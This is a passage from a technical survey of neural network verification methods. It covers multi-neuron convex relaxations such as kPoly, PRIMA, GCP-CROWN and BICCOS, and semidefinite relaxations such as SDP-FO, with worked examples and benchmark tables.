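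The comparison used CIFAR-10 images and started all the dual solvers from CROWN's solution. Interval arithmetic was the fastest, but its bounds were consistently very loose. CROWN was tighter and needed only a single backward pass. The decomposition came closer to the LP value than the older dual solver did in the same time, but it took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. Gurobi, a commercial LP solver, gave the exact LP value and was by far the slowest. Stopping it early made its bounds much worse and saved hardly any time, because each of its steps takes so long. Some of the difference in speed comes from hardware, since Gurobi ran on four processor cores and the dual solvers ran on a GPU.

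A thousand times the cost of CROWN sounds like a bad deal, but it depends on what happens to the bounds afterwards. De Palma and colleagues put each bounding method into the same branch-and-bound verifier, which needs a bound for every subproblem. They gave it an hour for each of 100 robustness queries. These are the results for the network with 6,244 neurons:

| Bounding method | Mean time | Mean number of subproblems | Timed out |
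|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation with fixed slopes | 3,043 s | 736,415 | 84% |
| Gurobi | 1,237 s | 2,737 | 17% |
| Older dual solver | 639 s | 73,592 | 13% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 499 s | 80,704 | 10% |

Dividing time by subproblems gives roughly 0.45 seconds per subproblem for Gurobi, 0.006 for the decomposition and 0.004 for propagation. The decomposition therefore took only about 50% longer per subproblem than propagation in this verifier, and its tighter bounds far more than made up for that. Gurobi had the tightest bounds and needed by far the fewest subproblems, but the decomposition won overall because its bounds were nearly as tight and each subproblem took less than a seventieth of the time. The test favours intermediate methods, because the dataset leaves out queries that are easy for every method and those that are hopeless for nearly every method.

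Propagation did badly here because its slopes were fixed. Xu and colleagues compared optimised slopes with an earlier version of the decomposition verifier on the larger collection that these queries come from. On the same network, optimised slopes took 375 seconds on average and timed out on 8.5% of queries, compared with 511 seconds and 11.4% for the decomposition. On a deeper network, the average times were 82 and 230 seconds. On the hardest queries for the smallest network, they were nearly equal, at 634 and 628 seconds. These measurements are from 2020 and 2021 and are a poor guide to current running times, but they suggest that by then a verifier could get most of the LP's precision without an LP solver.

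## Constraints that join several neurons

Fast bound propagation with well-chosen slopes gets close to the bound from the linear program (LP) over the triangles. In the four-neuron example, the LP gives an upper bound of 3.5, while the true maximum is 2. To get below 3.5, a verifier needs constraints that the triangles don't imply. One way to find them is to look at how the inputs of different neurons depend on each other.

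### What joining two neurons gains

Let $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$ be the inputs of $a_1$ and $a_2$. Each can take any value from $-2$ to 2, but they can't both be far from zero, because

$$|z_1|+|z_2|=2\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)\le2.$$

On a plot, the possible pairs fill a diamond instead of the whole square. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is half of $z+|z|$,

$$a_1+a_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{2}+\frac{|z_1|+|z_2|}{2}\;\le\;\frac{z_1+z_2}{2}+1.$$

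The right-hand side equals $x_1+1$, so $a_1+a_2$ is at most 2. The triangles for $a_3$ and $a_4$ still allow $a_3-a_4$ to reach $\frac12$, so the bound on the output falls from 3.5 to 2.5.

If the verifier used only the two separate ranges, it would have to allow $|z_1|+|z_2|$ to reach 4. The same calculation would then end in $+2$ instead of $+1$, which is the sum of the two upper triangle faces. No other calculation could get a tighter bound from these ranges, because when two inputs vary independently, every behaviour of one neuron can occur with every behaviour of the other. The smallest convex region around all these combinations contains every pairing of a point in one triangle with a point in the other. The improvement therefore comes entirely from excluding the corners of the square.

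It therefore matters which neurons a verifier joins. The neurons $a_3$ and $a_4$ have the same input, so relaxing them jointly forces $a_3=a_4$. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses such a pair as its introductory example. But joining $a_1$ with $a_3$ gains nothing, because $x_3$ is independent of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Neurons joined | Bound on $f$ |
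|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| $a_1$ with $a_3$, $a_2$ with $a_4$ | 3.5 |
| $a_3$ with $a_4$ | 3 |
| $a_1$ with $a_2$ | 2.5 |
| $a_1$ with $a_2$, $a_3$ with $a_4$ | 2 |

### Choosing groups and computing their hulls

In 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, built a verifier called kPoly on this idea. They illustrate it with the same $z_1$ and $z_2$ and arrive at the same joint constraint. kPoly divides the unstable neurons of a layer into groups of $k$ and treats each group as follows:

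1. Use DeepPoly to bound every sum of the group's inputs in which each input has coefficient $-1$, 0 or 1. This gives $3^k-1$ constraints. For a pair, four of them are the ends of the two ranges and the other four bound $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$ from both sides.
2. Cut the resulting region into $2^k$ pieces, one for each on/off pattern. Every ReLU in the group is linear on each piece.
3. Compute the convex hull of all the pieces together, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. The result is a list of inequalities on the group's inputs and outputs.
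4. Add these inequalities to the LP, and use it to tighten hidden bounds or to bound the output.

For $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first step recovers the diamond exactly. Singh and colleagues prove that the joint relaxation is strictly smaller than the triangles whenever at least one group's region is strictly smaller than its box. But a smaller relaxation doesn't guarantee a better bound on every output. If the output were $a_1$ alone, the triangle would already give the right maximum.

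The third step is the slowest, because the time needed to compute a hull can grow exponentially with $k$. kPoly computes exact hulls only for groups of two or three. For a group of five, it computes the hull of each of the ten triples inside the group and keeps all their inequalities.

kPoly forms its groups by putting neurons with large triangles together. In the four-neuron example, the triangles of $a_1$ and $a_2$ have area 2 and those of $a_3$ and $a_4$ have area $\frac12$, so the rule gives the right pairs. The rule made little difference when Singh and colleagues tested 100 images on a small convolutional network trained to classify digits. kPoly proved 35 of the images robust with this rule and 34 with random groups.

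With triangles alone, the same program proved 20 of these 100 images robust. This is the paper's cleanest evidence that joint constraints help, because little else differs between the two versions. The full method was much slower, averaging 477 seconds per image over all 980 correctly classified images for this network, while the triangle-only version took 9 seconds per image.

Other comparisons show larger gains, but those gains have several causes. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, kPoly proved 506 of 950 images robust at 464 seconds per image, while DeepPoly proved 259 at 0.9 seconds per image. But on this network kPoly also tightened the bounds on hidden neurons with an LP solver, and it used the exact MILP encoding for part of that work. On four networks trained for robustness, where the LP bound is often already fairly tight, kPoly proved only 2 to 40 more images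 robust than DeepPoly.

Singh and colleagues also sent a small input box through the nine-layer network and measured the volume of the box of possible outputs. The volume was about nine million times smaller with joined pairs than with triangles, and about 1.5 billion times smaller with joined triples. These factors are so large because the volume multiplies the ranges of the network's ten outputs. On average, each output range was about 5 times narrower with pairs and 8 times narrower with triples.

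kPoly's groups don't overlap, so it misses any dependency between neurons in different groups. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, let groups overlap. A layer of 100 unstable neurons contains 161,700 triples, which is too many to use, so PRIMA first divides the layer into smaller sets. Within each set it then picks groups of three to five neurons and limits how many neurons any two groups share. More groups and more overlap give tighter bounds at a higher cost.

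To afford this many groups, PRIMA needs cheaper hulls. It builds each hull in stages, adding one output at a time, so most of the work happens in fewer dimensions. For $a_1$ and $a_2$ this goes as follows:

- Split the diamond at $z_1=0$. In the half where $z_1\ge0$, the hull of $a_2$ over the inputs gives $a_2\le\frac{z_2-z_1}{2}+1$. In the half where $z_1\le0$, it gives $a_2\le\frac{z_2+z_1}{2}+1$.
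- Add $a_1$, which equals $z_1$ in the first half and 0 in the second. Both inequalities then become $a_1+a_2\le\frac{z_1+z_2}{2}+1$.
- An inequality that holds in both halves also holds for their common hull, so this is a valid joint constraint.

PRIMA also replaces the exact hull computation with a polynomial-time approximation that always contains the true hull. Each constraint may be slightly looser, but Müller and colleagues could process up to a hundred times as many groups. They report proofs for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 30% and 34% more on networks with the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh. They describe PRIMA as competitive with GPU-based branch-and-bound on ReLU networks. Its wider range may be the more lasting advantage, since it handles any bounded activation function and verified a self-driving network with more than 100,000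 neurons in a few minutes.

### One neuron with all its inputs

The previous section reached the same bound of 2.5 without joining $a_1$ to $a_2$, using inequalities such as $a_1\le1+x_1$ that relate one neuron to its individual inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues developed this approach in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. The inequalities come from a general formula that is easy to check.

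Take a neuron $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$ with positive weights and inputs $x_i\in[L_i,U_i]$. Let $s$ be its on/off variable from the exact encoding, with $s=1$ when the neuron is on. For any subset $I$ of the inputs,

$$y\;\le\;\sum_{i\in I}w_i\big(x_i-L_i(1-s)\big)+s\Big(b+\sum_{i\notin I}w_iU_i\Big).$$

When the neuron is on, the right-hand side is $w\cdot x+b$ with every input outside $I$ replaced by its largest value, so it is at least $y$. When the neuron is off, $y$ is 0 and the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative terms $w_i(x_i-L_i)$. For an input with a negative weight, $L_i$ and $U_i$ swap places.

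If $I$ is empty, the inequality becomes $y\le us$. If $I$ contains every input, it becomes $y\le z-l(1-s)$, where $z$ is the neuron's total input and $[l,u]$ is its interval range. These are the two upper constraints of the exact encoding, which the triangle already covers. All other subsets give new constraints. For $a_1$ with $I=\{x_1\}$, the terms in $s$ cancel and leave $a_1\le1+x_1$.

The $n$ inputs of a neuron have $2^n$ subsets, each giving one inequality, so no solver can list all the inequalities for a neuron that takes a 784-pixel image as input. Instead, given a candidate solution, the solver can find the subset with the smallest right-hand side by checking each input separately. Input $i$ belongs in $I$ if $w_i(x_i-L_i(1-s))$ is smaller than $s\,w_iU_i$. One pass over the inputs therefore finds the inequality that the candidate violates most, if it violates any. The solver adds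 this inequality, finds a new candidate and repeats.

*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (De Palma et al., 2021) presents a faster solver built on this step. The solver works on the dual problem and starts from the ordinary relaxation, without the extra inequalities. It periodically adds the most violated inequality for each neuron to an active set, and it adjusts multipliers only for the inequalities in that set, keeping the others at 0. As with the other dual solvers, any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the method remains sound even though it leaves out most of the inequalities.

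This approach and kPoly's each remove errors that the other can't. In the four-neuron example, the inequalities above can't remove the error in $a_3-a_4$, but joining those two neurons can. Mao and colleagues give the opposite example, a network that computes the larger of two numbers in $[0,1]$ as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. It has only one unstable neuron, so kPoly has nothing to join and gets the triangle's upper bound of 1.5 for any $k$. The inequality $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\le1-x_2$ gives the exact maximum of 1.

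### Cuts inside bound propagation

All the methods so far finish by solving an LP or running a special solver. Bound propagation is faster, but its backward pass replaces each neuron with a single line and has no obvious place for a constraint on two neurons. GCP-CROWN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), handles such a constraint the way INVPROP handles the output constraint, by multiplying it by some $\gamma\ge0$ and adding the result to the objective.

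The joint constraint from the example says that $1+\frac{z_1+z_2}{2}-a_1-a_2$ is never negative, so adding $\gamma$ times this expression to $f$ can only raise it:

$$f\;\le\;(1-\gamma)(a_1+a_2)+\gamma(1+x_1)+a_3-a_4.$$

The backward pass now starts from the right-hand side instead of $f$. It returns $3.5-\gamma$ for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so $\gamma=0$ gives the old bound of 3.5, and gradient steps on $\gamma$ lower the bound to 2.5. The verifier optimises $\gamma$ and the slopes together and runs the whole computation on a GPU.

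Such a constraint is called a cutting plane, or cut, because it cuts away part of the relaxation without removing any behaviour that matters for the query. In GCP-CROWN, cuts can also involve the on/off variables. The cuts come from a MILP solver, which generates many of them anyway to speed up its own search. Shmuel and Katz object that this may not scale to larger networks, since the MILP solver has to handle the whole network first.

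BICCOS (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) gets its cuts from branch-and-bound itself. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with all the neurons in a set $P$ on and all those in a set $N$ off. Any counterexample must then differ from this pattern in at least one neuron, so it satisfies

$$\sum_{i\in P}s_i-\sum_{i\in N}s_i\;\le\;|P|-1.$$

Suppose the property is $f<2.7$. When $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both on, their sum is $2x_1$ and $f$ is at most 2.5, so this subproblem contains no counterexample. The resulting cut is $s_1+s_2\le1$. In the rest of the problem, the encoding gives $a_1\le2s_1$ and $a_2\le2s_2$, so the cut implies $a_1+a_2\le2$. The output is again at most 2.5, which completes the proof without further splitting. Splitting on $a_1$ alone is less useful, because the triangles still allow 3.5 in the half where $a_1$ is on.

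The cut $s_1+s_2\le1$ is valid only for this query, because the network does not satisfy it on every input. When $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, both neurons are on. The cut removes this input because the verifier has already shown that the property holds there.

A cut that involves fewer neurons removes more of the search space. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons from a refuted pattern and checks whether the shorter pattern still can't contain a counterexample. For example, if the verifier has refuted "$a_1$ off, $a_2$ off", BICCOS can drop $a_2$, because $f$ is at most 2.5 whenever $a_1$ is off. The shorter pattern gives the cut $s_1=1$.

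Both methods are in current use as components of α,β-CROWN, which came first in VNN-COMP 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The ranking doesn't show how much the cuts contributed, because α,β-CROWN also uses optimised slopes, splitting and, for small networks, a MILP solver.

### Joint constraints for a few neurons only

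BICCOS can't add constraints until the search has refuted a subproblem, and kPoly and PRIMA compute joint constraints for whole layers. Shmuel and Katz aim for a method that needs less computation and works before any splitting. Their partial multi-neuron relaxation joins only two or three neurons at a time. It runs in rounds, and each round starts with DeepPoly bounds, followed by three steps.

The method first scores each unstable neuron. It computes linear bounds on the network's output separately for the neuron's on and off cases, combines the two, and takes the average width of the resulting output range as the score. It then picks the two or three highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score. Shmuel and Katz adapted this score from a rule for choosing which neuron to split. They reason that a neuron worth splitting has a triangle that is too loose, so it should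 also benefit from a joint constraint.

The next step generates bounding planes. For each selected neuron, the method takes the neuron's output minus its input times the slope of its upper line. It then adds or subtracts these terms for at least two of the neurons and looks for the smallest constant that bounds the result. It does the same with the slopes of the lower lines. There are 4 sign patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so the method stops at three neurons.

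To find each constant, the method uses a generalised version of INVPROP that also works for activation functions other than ReLU and can use planes it has already found. It then repeats the calculation for every on/off combination of the selected neurons, with the exact linear function in place of the relaxation, and takes the weakest of the resulting bounds. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the selected neurons in the four-neuron example, both upper lines have slope $\frac12$ and one of the planes is

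$$\Big(a_1-\frac{z_1}{2}\Big)+\Big(a_2-\frac{z_2}{2}\Big)\;\le\;c.$$

Without splitting, each bracket is at most 1, so $c=2$. In the four combinations, the left-hand side equals $x_1$, $x_2$, $-x_2$ and $-x_1$, all at most 1. The split therefore gives $c=1$, the exact joint constraint, without computing a hull.

The last step feeds the planes to an LP solver to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. A forward pass uses the constraints on a neuron's own layer and the layers before it. A backward pass uses the constraints on the neuron's own layer and the layers after it, including the assumption that the property fails. The next round starts from the tighter bounds. The method stops when it finds a contradiction (which proves the property), when a round changes nothing, or after a set number of rounds.

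Repeating the rounds can prove more than a joint constraint does on its own. With $a_1+a_2\le x_1+1$, a counterexample to $f<2.2$ would need $a_3-a_4\ge0.2$. The triangles over $[-1,1]$ allow this only if $|x_3|\le0.6$. The triangles over that smaller range are thinner and allow it only if $|x_3|\le0.2$. Over this last range, $a_3-a_4$ is at most 0.1, which contradicts the required 0.2. With triangles alone, the same assumption left this property undecided.

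Shmuel and Katz added their method to Marabou, a verifier that splits cases and by default uses DeepPoly to tighten bounds. They replaced only the first call to DeepPoly, because running the new method on every subproblem would have taken too long. Mao and colleagues mention that an earlier verifier by Ferrari and colleagues also did best when it applied joint constraints before branching. Shmuel and Katz tested their method on 344 local robustness queries for six small digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. The table shows how many queries Marabou solved with each method used for the first tightening. LeakyReLU is a ReLU variant that multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to 0.

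| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | LP passes without joint planes | Partial, random neurons | Partial, selected neurons | Joint planes for nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 33 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
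| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 36 | 18 | 18 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 194 | 273 | 301 | 94 |

(For the first four networks together, the paper's text credits DeepPoly with 156 solved queries, but the rows of its table add up to 174, and only 174 fits the overall total of 202.)

The partial method solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, 65 of them on the network with eight layers of 100 neurons. The LP passes alone solved no more than DeepPoly on that network, so the gain there must come from the joint planes. Randomly chosen neurons did just as well there, so the selection rule doesn't explain the gain. Selection made a difference on only two of the six networks, one with sign and max operations and the other with bilinear and softmax operations. Random groups in kPoly also did nearly as well as chosen ones. On plain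 networks, using some joint constraints seems to matter more than which neurons they join.

Computing joint planes for nearly all neurons usually took too long to be useful. On the bilinear network, this solved all 36 queries, seven more than the partial method, but took 6,485 seconds on average. The partial method got most of its benefit from the first round. It solved 298 queries with one round and 301 with up to ten, while the average time per solved query rose from 451 to 619 seconds. DeepPoly averaged 751 seconds, but over a different and smaller set of queries. On five of the six networks, several dozen easy queries became slower, because DeepPoly alone would have settled them before the joint planes were ready.

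This is promising but narrow evidence for a middle setting. The networks have between 280 and 800 hidden neurons, and Shmuel and Katz tested inside a single verifier, on machines with two processor cores. On four of the six networks, including both where the selection rule made a difference, all 36 queries concern the same image. The column for nearly all neurons comes from their own implementation, which joins consecutive neurons in each layer, so it is weak evidence of how PRIMA would have performed. They list comparisons with PRIMA and kPoly as future work.

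### What joint relaxations can't do

A verifier that joined every neuron in a layer would get the exact answer in the four-neuron example. Mao and colleagues cite a result showing that this is true of every network with one hidden layer. Triangles are much weaker. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions have at least one network whose exact bounds a given relaxation can find. Joint relaxations can handle every function of one variable made of straight pieces with a single layer, while the paper establishes this for triangles only when the function is convex. Triangles cannot give exact bounds for any network that computes the larger of two numbers.

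One might hope that joining enough neurons would also give exact bounds for deep networks. Mao and colleagues prove that it doesn't, even if the verifier computes the best possible convex relaxation of each whole layer. Their example has two inputs in $[-1,1]$ and two neurons in its first hidden layer:

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1.5x_2-0.5),\qquad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+1.5x_2-0.5).$$

The possible values of $(u_1,u_2)$ form a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two thin spikes that run along the axes to $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, and a verifier has to find its minimum. The true minimum is 1, but any convex region that contains $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ also contains their midpoint, $(1,1)$, where the output is 0. A relaxation that handles each layer separately cannot exclude this point, because constraints on later layers do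 not restrict which values an earlier layer can produce. Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

Joining neurons across layers helps with this network but not in general. For a network with $L$ layers, a joint relaxation of all $L$ layers is exact. Mao and colleagues show that jointly relaxing any fixed fraction of the layers below 1, even 99%, is not always exact. Their proof inserts extra layers that pass values on unchanged, until the two parts of the network that need joining are too far apart to be relaxed together.

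They also show two ways around the limit. One is to replace the network, since any network has an equivalent that computes the same function on the region and for which a layer-by-layer joint relaxation gives exact bounds. This is impossible with triangle relaxations. The method isn't practical, though, because constructing the new network requires the exact bounds that the verifier is trying to find.

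The other way is to split the problem. The example above becomes easy once the verifier treats the triangle and the two spikes separately, since each is convex. Mao and colleagues compare branch-and-bound using the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation with branch-and-bound using any single-neuron relaxation. In the worst case over splitting orders, the joint version never needs more subproblems to get exact bounds, and in one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer. This comparison is less favourable to joint relaxations than it sounds, because it counts subproblems rather than time, and computing the best joint relaxation of a wide layer is intractable. It also assumes that the single-neuron version keeps splitting until no unstable neuron is left, whereas in practice a verifier stops as soon as its bound proves the property.

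## Semidefinite relaxations

kPoly and PRIMA can only relate neurons that they have put in the same group. A semidefinite relaxation introduces a variable for the product of every pair of neurons, so it can in principle relate any two. It is much tighter than the triangle relaxation on some queries, but the number of variables grows with the square of the network's size.

### Replacing products with matrix entries

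A ReLU with input $z$ and output $a$ satisfies three constraints:

$$a\ge0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a(a-z)=0.$$

The third constraint forces $a$ to be either 0 or $z$, and the first two force it to be the larger of the two. The range $l\le z\le u$ is equivalent to the quadratic constraint $z^2\le(l+u)z-lu$. These constraints are exact, so optimising over them is as hard as verification.

The difficulty lies in the products $z^2$, $az$ and $a^2$. Put the variables in a vector $v=(1,z,a)$ and form the matrix of all their products:

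$$X=vv^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&z&a\\ z&z^2&az\\ a&az&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If each entry of $X$ is treated as a separate variable, all the constraints are linear except the requirement that the entries be products, which means that $X$ has rank one. For instance, the constraint $a(a-z)=0$ only requires the entry for $a^2$ to equal the entry for $az$. The relaxation replaces the rank-one requirement with the weaker one that $X$ be positive semidefinite, meaning that $p^\top Xp\ge0$ for every vector $p$. Every true product matrix satisfies this, because $p^\top vv^\top p=(p\cdot v)^2$. The relaxed entries may not be actual products, but any combination of them that represents a square still can't be negative. Optimising a linear expression under such constraints is called semidefinite programming (SDP).

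We write $\langle z^2\rangle$ for the entry that replaces $z^2$. The condition on $X$ implies $w^2\le\langle w^2\rangle$ for any linear expression $w$ in the variables, which is enough to derive the bounds for the four-neuron example.

### One neuron and two neurons

Expanding $(a-\frac z2)^2$ gives $a^2-az+\frac{z^2}4$, and the first two terms cancel. Therefore

$$\Big(a-\frac z2\Big)^2\le\frac{\langle z^2\rangle}4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\le\frac z2+\frac{\sqrt{\langle z^2\rangle}}2.$$

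For a single neuron, the semidefinite relaxation is no tighter than the triangle. The input of $a_1$ lies in $[-2,2]$, so $\langle z^2\rangle$ is at most 4 and the bound is $\frac z2+1$, which is the upper face of the triangle. If the input range is not symmetric about zero, the bound is slightly looser than the triangle's. For $[-1,2]$, the relaxation allows $a=0.71$ at $z=0$, while the triangle allows only 0.67.

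With $a_1$ and $a_2$ together, the inputs are $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$, so

$$\langle z_1^2\rangle+\langle z_2^2\rangle=2\langle x_1^2\rangle+2\langle x_2^2\rangle\le4.$$

The two separate ranges would allow this sum to reach 8. The squares of $a_1-\frac{z_1}2$ and $a_2-\frac{z_2}2$ add up to at most 1, so the sum of the two numbers is at most $\sqrt2$. This gives $a_1+a_2\le x_1+\sqrt2$, which is at most about 2.41. The triangles gave an upper bound of 3, and the true maximum is 2.

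For $a_3$ and $a_4$, which have the same input $x_3$, the basic relaxation is no tighter than the triangles. It allows the average of two cases, $x_3=1$ and $x_3=-1$, with $a_3$ correct and $a_4=0$ in both. This average has $x_3=0$, $a_3=\frac12$ and $a_4=0$. It satisfies $a_4\ge x_3$, although the first case does not, and it satisfies the semidefinite constraint because an average of true squares is never negative. So $a_3-a_4$ can still reach $\frac12$, and the bound on the whole output is about 2.91, which proves $f<3.2$ but not $f<2.7$.

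The matrix contains an entry for $a_3a_4$, but no constraint uses it. Multiplying $a_3\ge0$ by $a_4-x_3\ge0$ gives $a_3a_4\ge a_3x_3=a_3^2$, and swapping the neurons gives $a_3a_4\ge a_4^2$. Together these imply $\langle(a_3-a_4)^2\rangle\le0$, so $a_3=a_4$. Adding these constraints lowers the bound to 2.41, which proves $f<2.7$. A network has too many pairs of neurons for a verifier to add such products for all of them, so it would again have to choose which pairs to include.

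### The cost of a general solver

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) report in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that interior-point methods, the usual general-purpose solvers for these problems, take time that grows as $n^6$ and memory that grows as $n^4$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. At 10,000 neurons, the solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory. On fully connected networks with about 1,000 neurons, a commercial solver took 25 minutes per instance on four processor cores.

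A verifier can reduce this computation by decomposing the matrix by layer. The constraints only multiply neurons in the same layer or in adjacent layers, so the verifier can replace the large matrix with a smaller one for each pair of adjacent layers and require the entries that two matrices share to agree. By a standard theorem on completing matrices, this loses no precision as long as no constraint multiplies neurons from distant layers. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 paper by Batten and colleagues that tightens layer-based relaxations with extra linear constraints.

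For ten layers of 200 neurons, nine matrices with about 400 rows replace one with about 2,000. If solving time grows as the sixth power of the number of rows, this is more than 1,000 times faster. The speedup is much smaller when two adjacent layers hold most of the neurons. In CNN-B, a convolutional network that several of the papers below use, the two convolutional layers contain 16,384 of the 16,634 ReLUs.

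### SDP-FO

Dathathri and colleagues' own solver, SDP-FO, never stores the matrix. It multiplies each constraint by a non-negative weight and adds the result to the objective, as INVPROP does with the output constraint. Because the constraints are quadratic, the sum is a quadratic function of all the neuron values $x$:

$$c(\lambda)+g(\lambda)\cdot x+\tfrac12x^\top H(\lambda)x,$$

where $\lambda$ contains the weights. For any non-negative weights, the maximum of this function over the neurons' ranges is a valid upper bound on the original problem. Finding the maximum exactly is hard, but eigenvalues bound it. If the solver rescales each of $N$ neuron values to $[-1,1]$, the squared length of $x$ is at most $N$, so the quadratic term is at most $\frac N2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $H$ (or 0, if that eigenvalue is negative). SDP-FO uses a refined version of this bound that also covers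 the linear term, and lowers it by gradient steps on the weights.

An iterative method can estimate the eigenvalue from products of the matrix with a vector, and each product takes about as much work as a few passes through the network. Memory use therefore grows linearly with the number of neurons. An estimated eigenvalue doesn't guarantee a valid bound, so Dathathri and colleagues compute the eigenvalue by a full decomposition before reporting a result. On a large convolutional network, the decomposition takes 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for the estimate.

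They tested local robustness on 500 images per network, with a box around each image as the input region. The networks below are all verification-agnostic, and the two fully connected ones come from earlier papers. The table shows the percentage of images that survived a PGD attack and the percentage that each relaxation proved robust.

| Network | Radius | Survived attack | LP over triangles | SDP-FO |
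|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |
| Digits, fully connected, ordinary training | 0.05 | 46.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% |
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 0.1 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 2/255 | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

On one GPU, each instance took at most about 15 minutes for a fully connected network and 3 hours for a convolutional one. The gap between the verified and attack results is wider on the larger CNN-B, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds get looser as networks grow.

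The LP column makes the improvement look larger than it is. On CNN-B-Adv, *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports 21.5% for plain CROWN, which takes half a second per image. An LP over triangles can't be looser than CROWN when both use the same hidden bounds, so the LP's 2.2% probably reflects poor hidden bounds. Better hidden bounds also help SDP-FO, which almost closed the gap to the attack on the first network in the table when it used bounds from CROWN instead of interval arithmetic.

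Semidefinite relaxations can also handle quadratic properties. Dathathri and colleagues verified the decoder of an image generator, where the property limits the squared distance between the original image and its reconstruction. SDP-FO proved the property for half the images at a radius of about 0.5, whereas interval bounds reached only 0.01.

### Branch-and-bound on the same networks

β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier based on fast linear bounds, proved more images robust than SDP-FO on all seven convolutional networks that Wang and colleagues compared. The radius is 0.3 for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, and times are per image.

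| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | β-CROWN | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% (0.1 s) | 43.4% (>20 h) | 70.5% (21 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% (0.5 s) | 32.8% (>25 h) | 46.5% (32 s) | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5% (0.9 s) | 46.0% (>25 h) | 54.0% (12 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% (0.6 s) | 39.6% (>25 h) | 44.0% (6 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5% (0.7 s) | 40.0% (>25 h) | 46.0% (6 s) | 49.5% |
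| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5% (0.4 s) | 39.6% (>25 h) | 41.5% (50 s) | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0% (0.5 s) | 47.8% (>25 h) | 50.5% (6 s) | 57.5% |

CROWN without splitting proved slightly more than SDP-FO on CNN-A-Adv-4. On the digit network and the two Mix networks, SDP-FO proved clearly more than CROWN without splitting, but less than CROWN with splitting.

Liao and colleagues reprinted the CNN-B-Adv row in 2025 from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), which took its SDP-FO and β-CROWN figures from *Beta-CROWN*. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang and colleagues had quoted the SDP-FO percentage from the 2020 paper because rerunning the solver would have taken too long. That percentage comes from 500 images and the one for β-CROWN from 200, but the network classified nearly the same share of each set correctly under attack (64% and 65%).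 The choice of images is therefore unlikely to explain the difference of almost 14 percentage points between the two methods.

The times are harder to compare. Wang and colleagues put SDP-FO at 5,400 GPU-hours for 200 images, or 27 hours per image. This matches nine competing classes at the maximum of 3 hours each, but Dathathri and colleagues report that most instances finished sooner. The 32 seconds for β-CROWN is an average over the images on which it ran. The ratio of about 3,000 between the two times is therefore too high.

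Wang and colleagues also compared β-CROWN's and SDP-FO's bounds for a single competing class on 100 images for each of two networks. β-CROWN took 3 minutes per bound and SDP-FO took 178 on average, and β-CROWN's bound was tighter on every image. This comparison is better evidence than the reprinted row, and it still clearly favours branch-and-bound.

The 2025 reprint also mislabels a result of 27% in 361 seconds as "refined β-CROWN", but the 2022 table gives those figures for a MILP solver that uses hidden bounds from α-CROWN. In the 2022 table, GCP-CROWN improves on β-CROWN for all seven networks and reaches 48.5% on CNN-B-Adv in 58 seconds.

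### Why the norm matters

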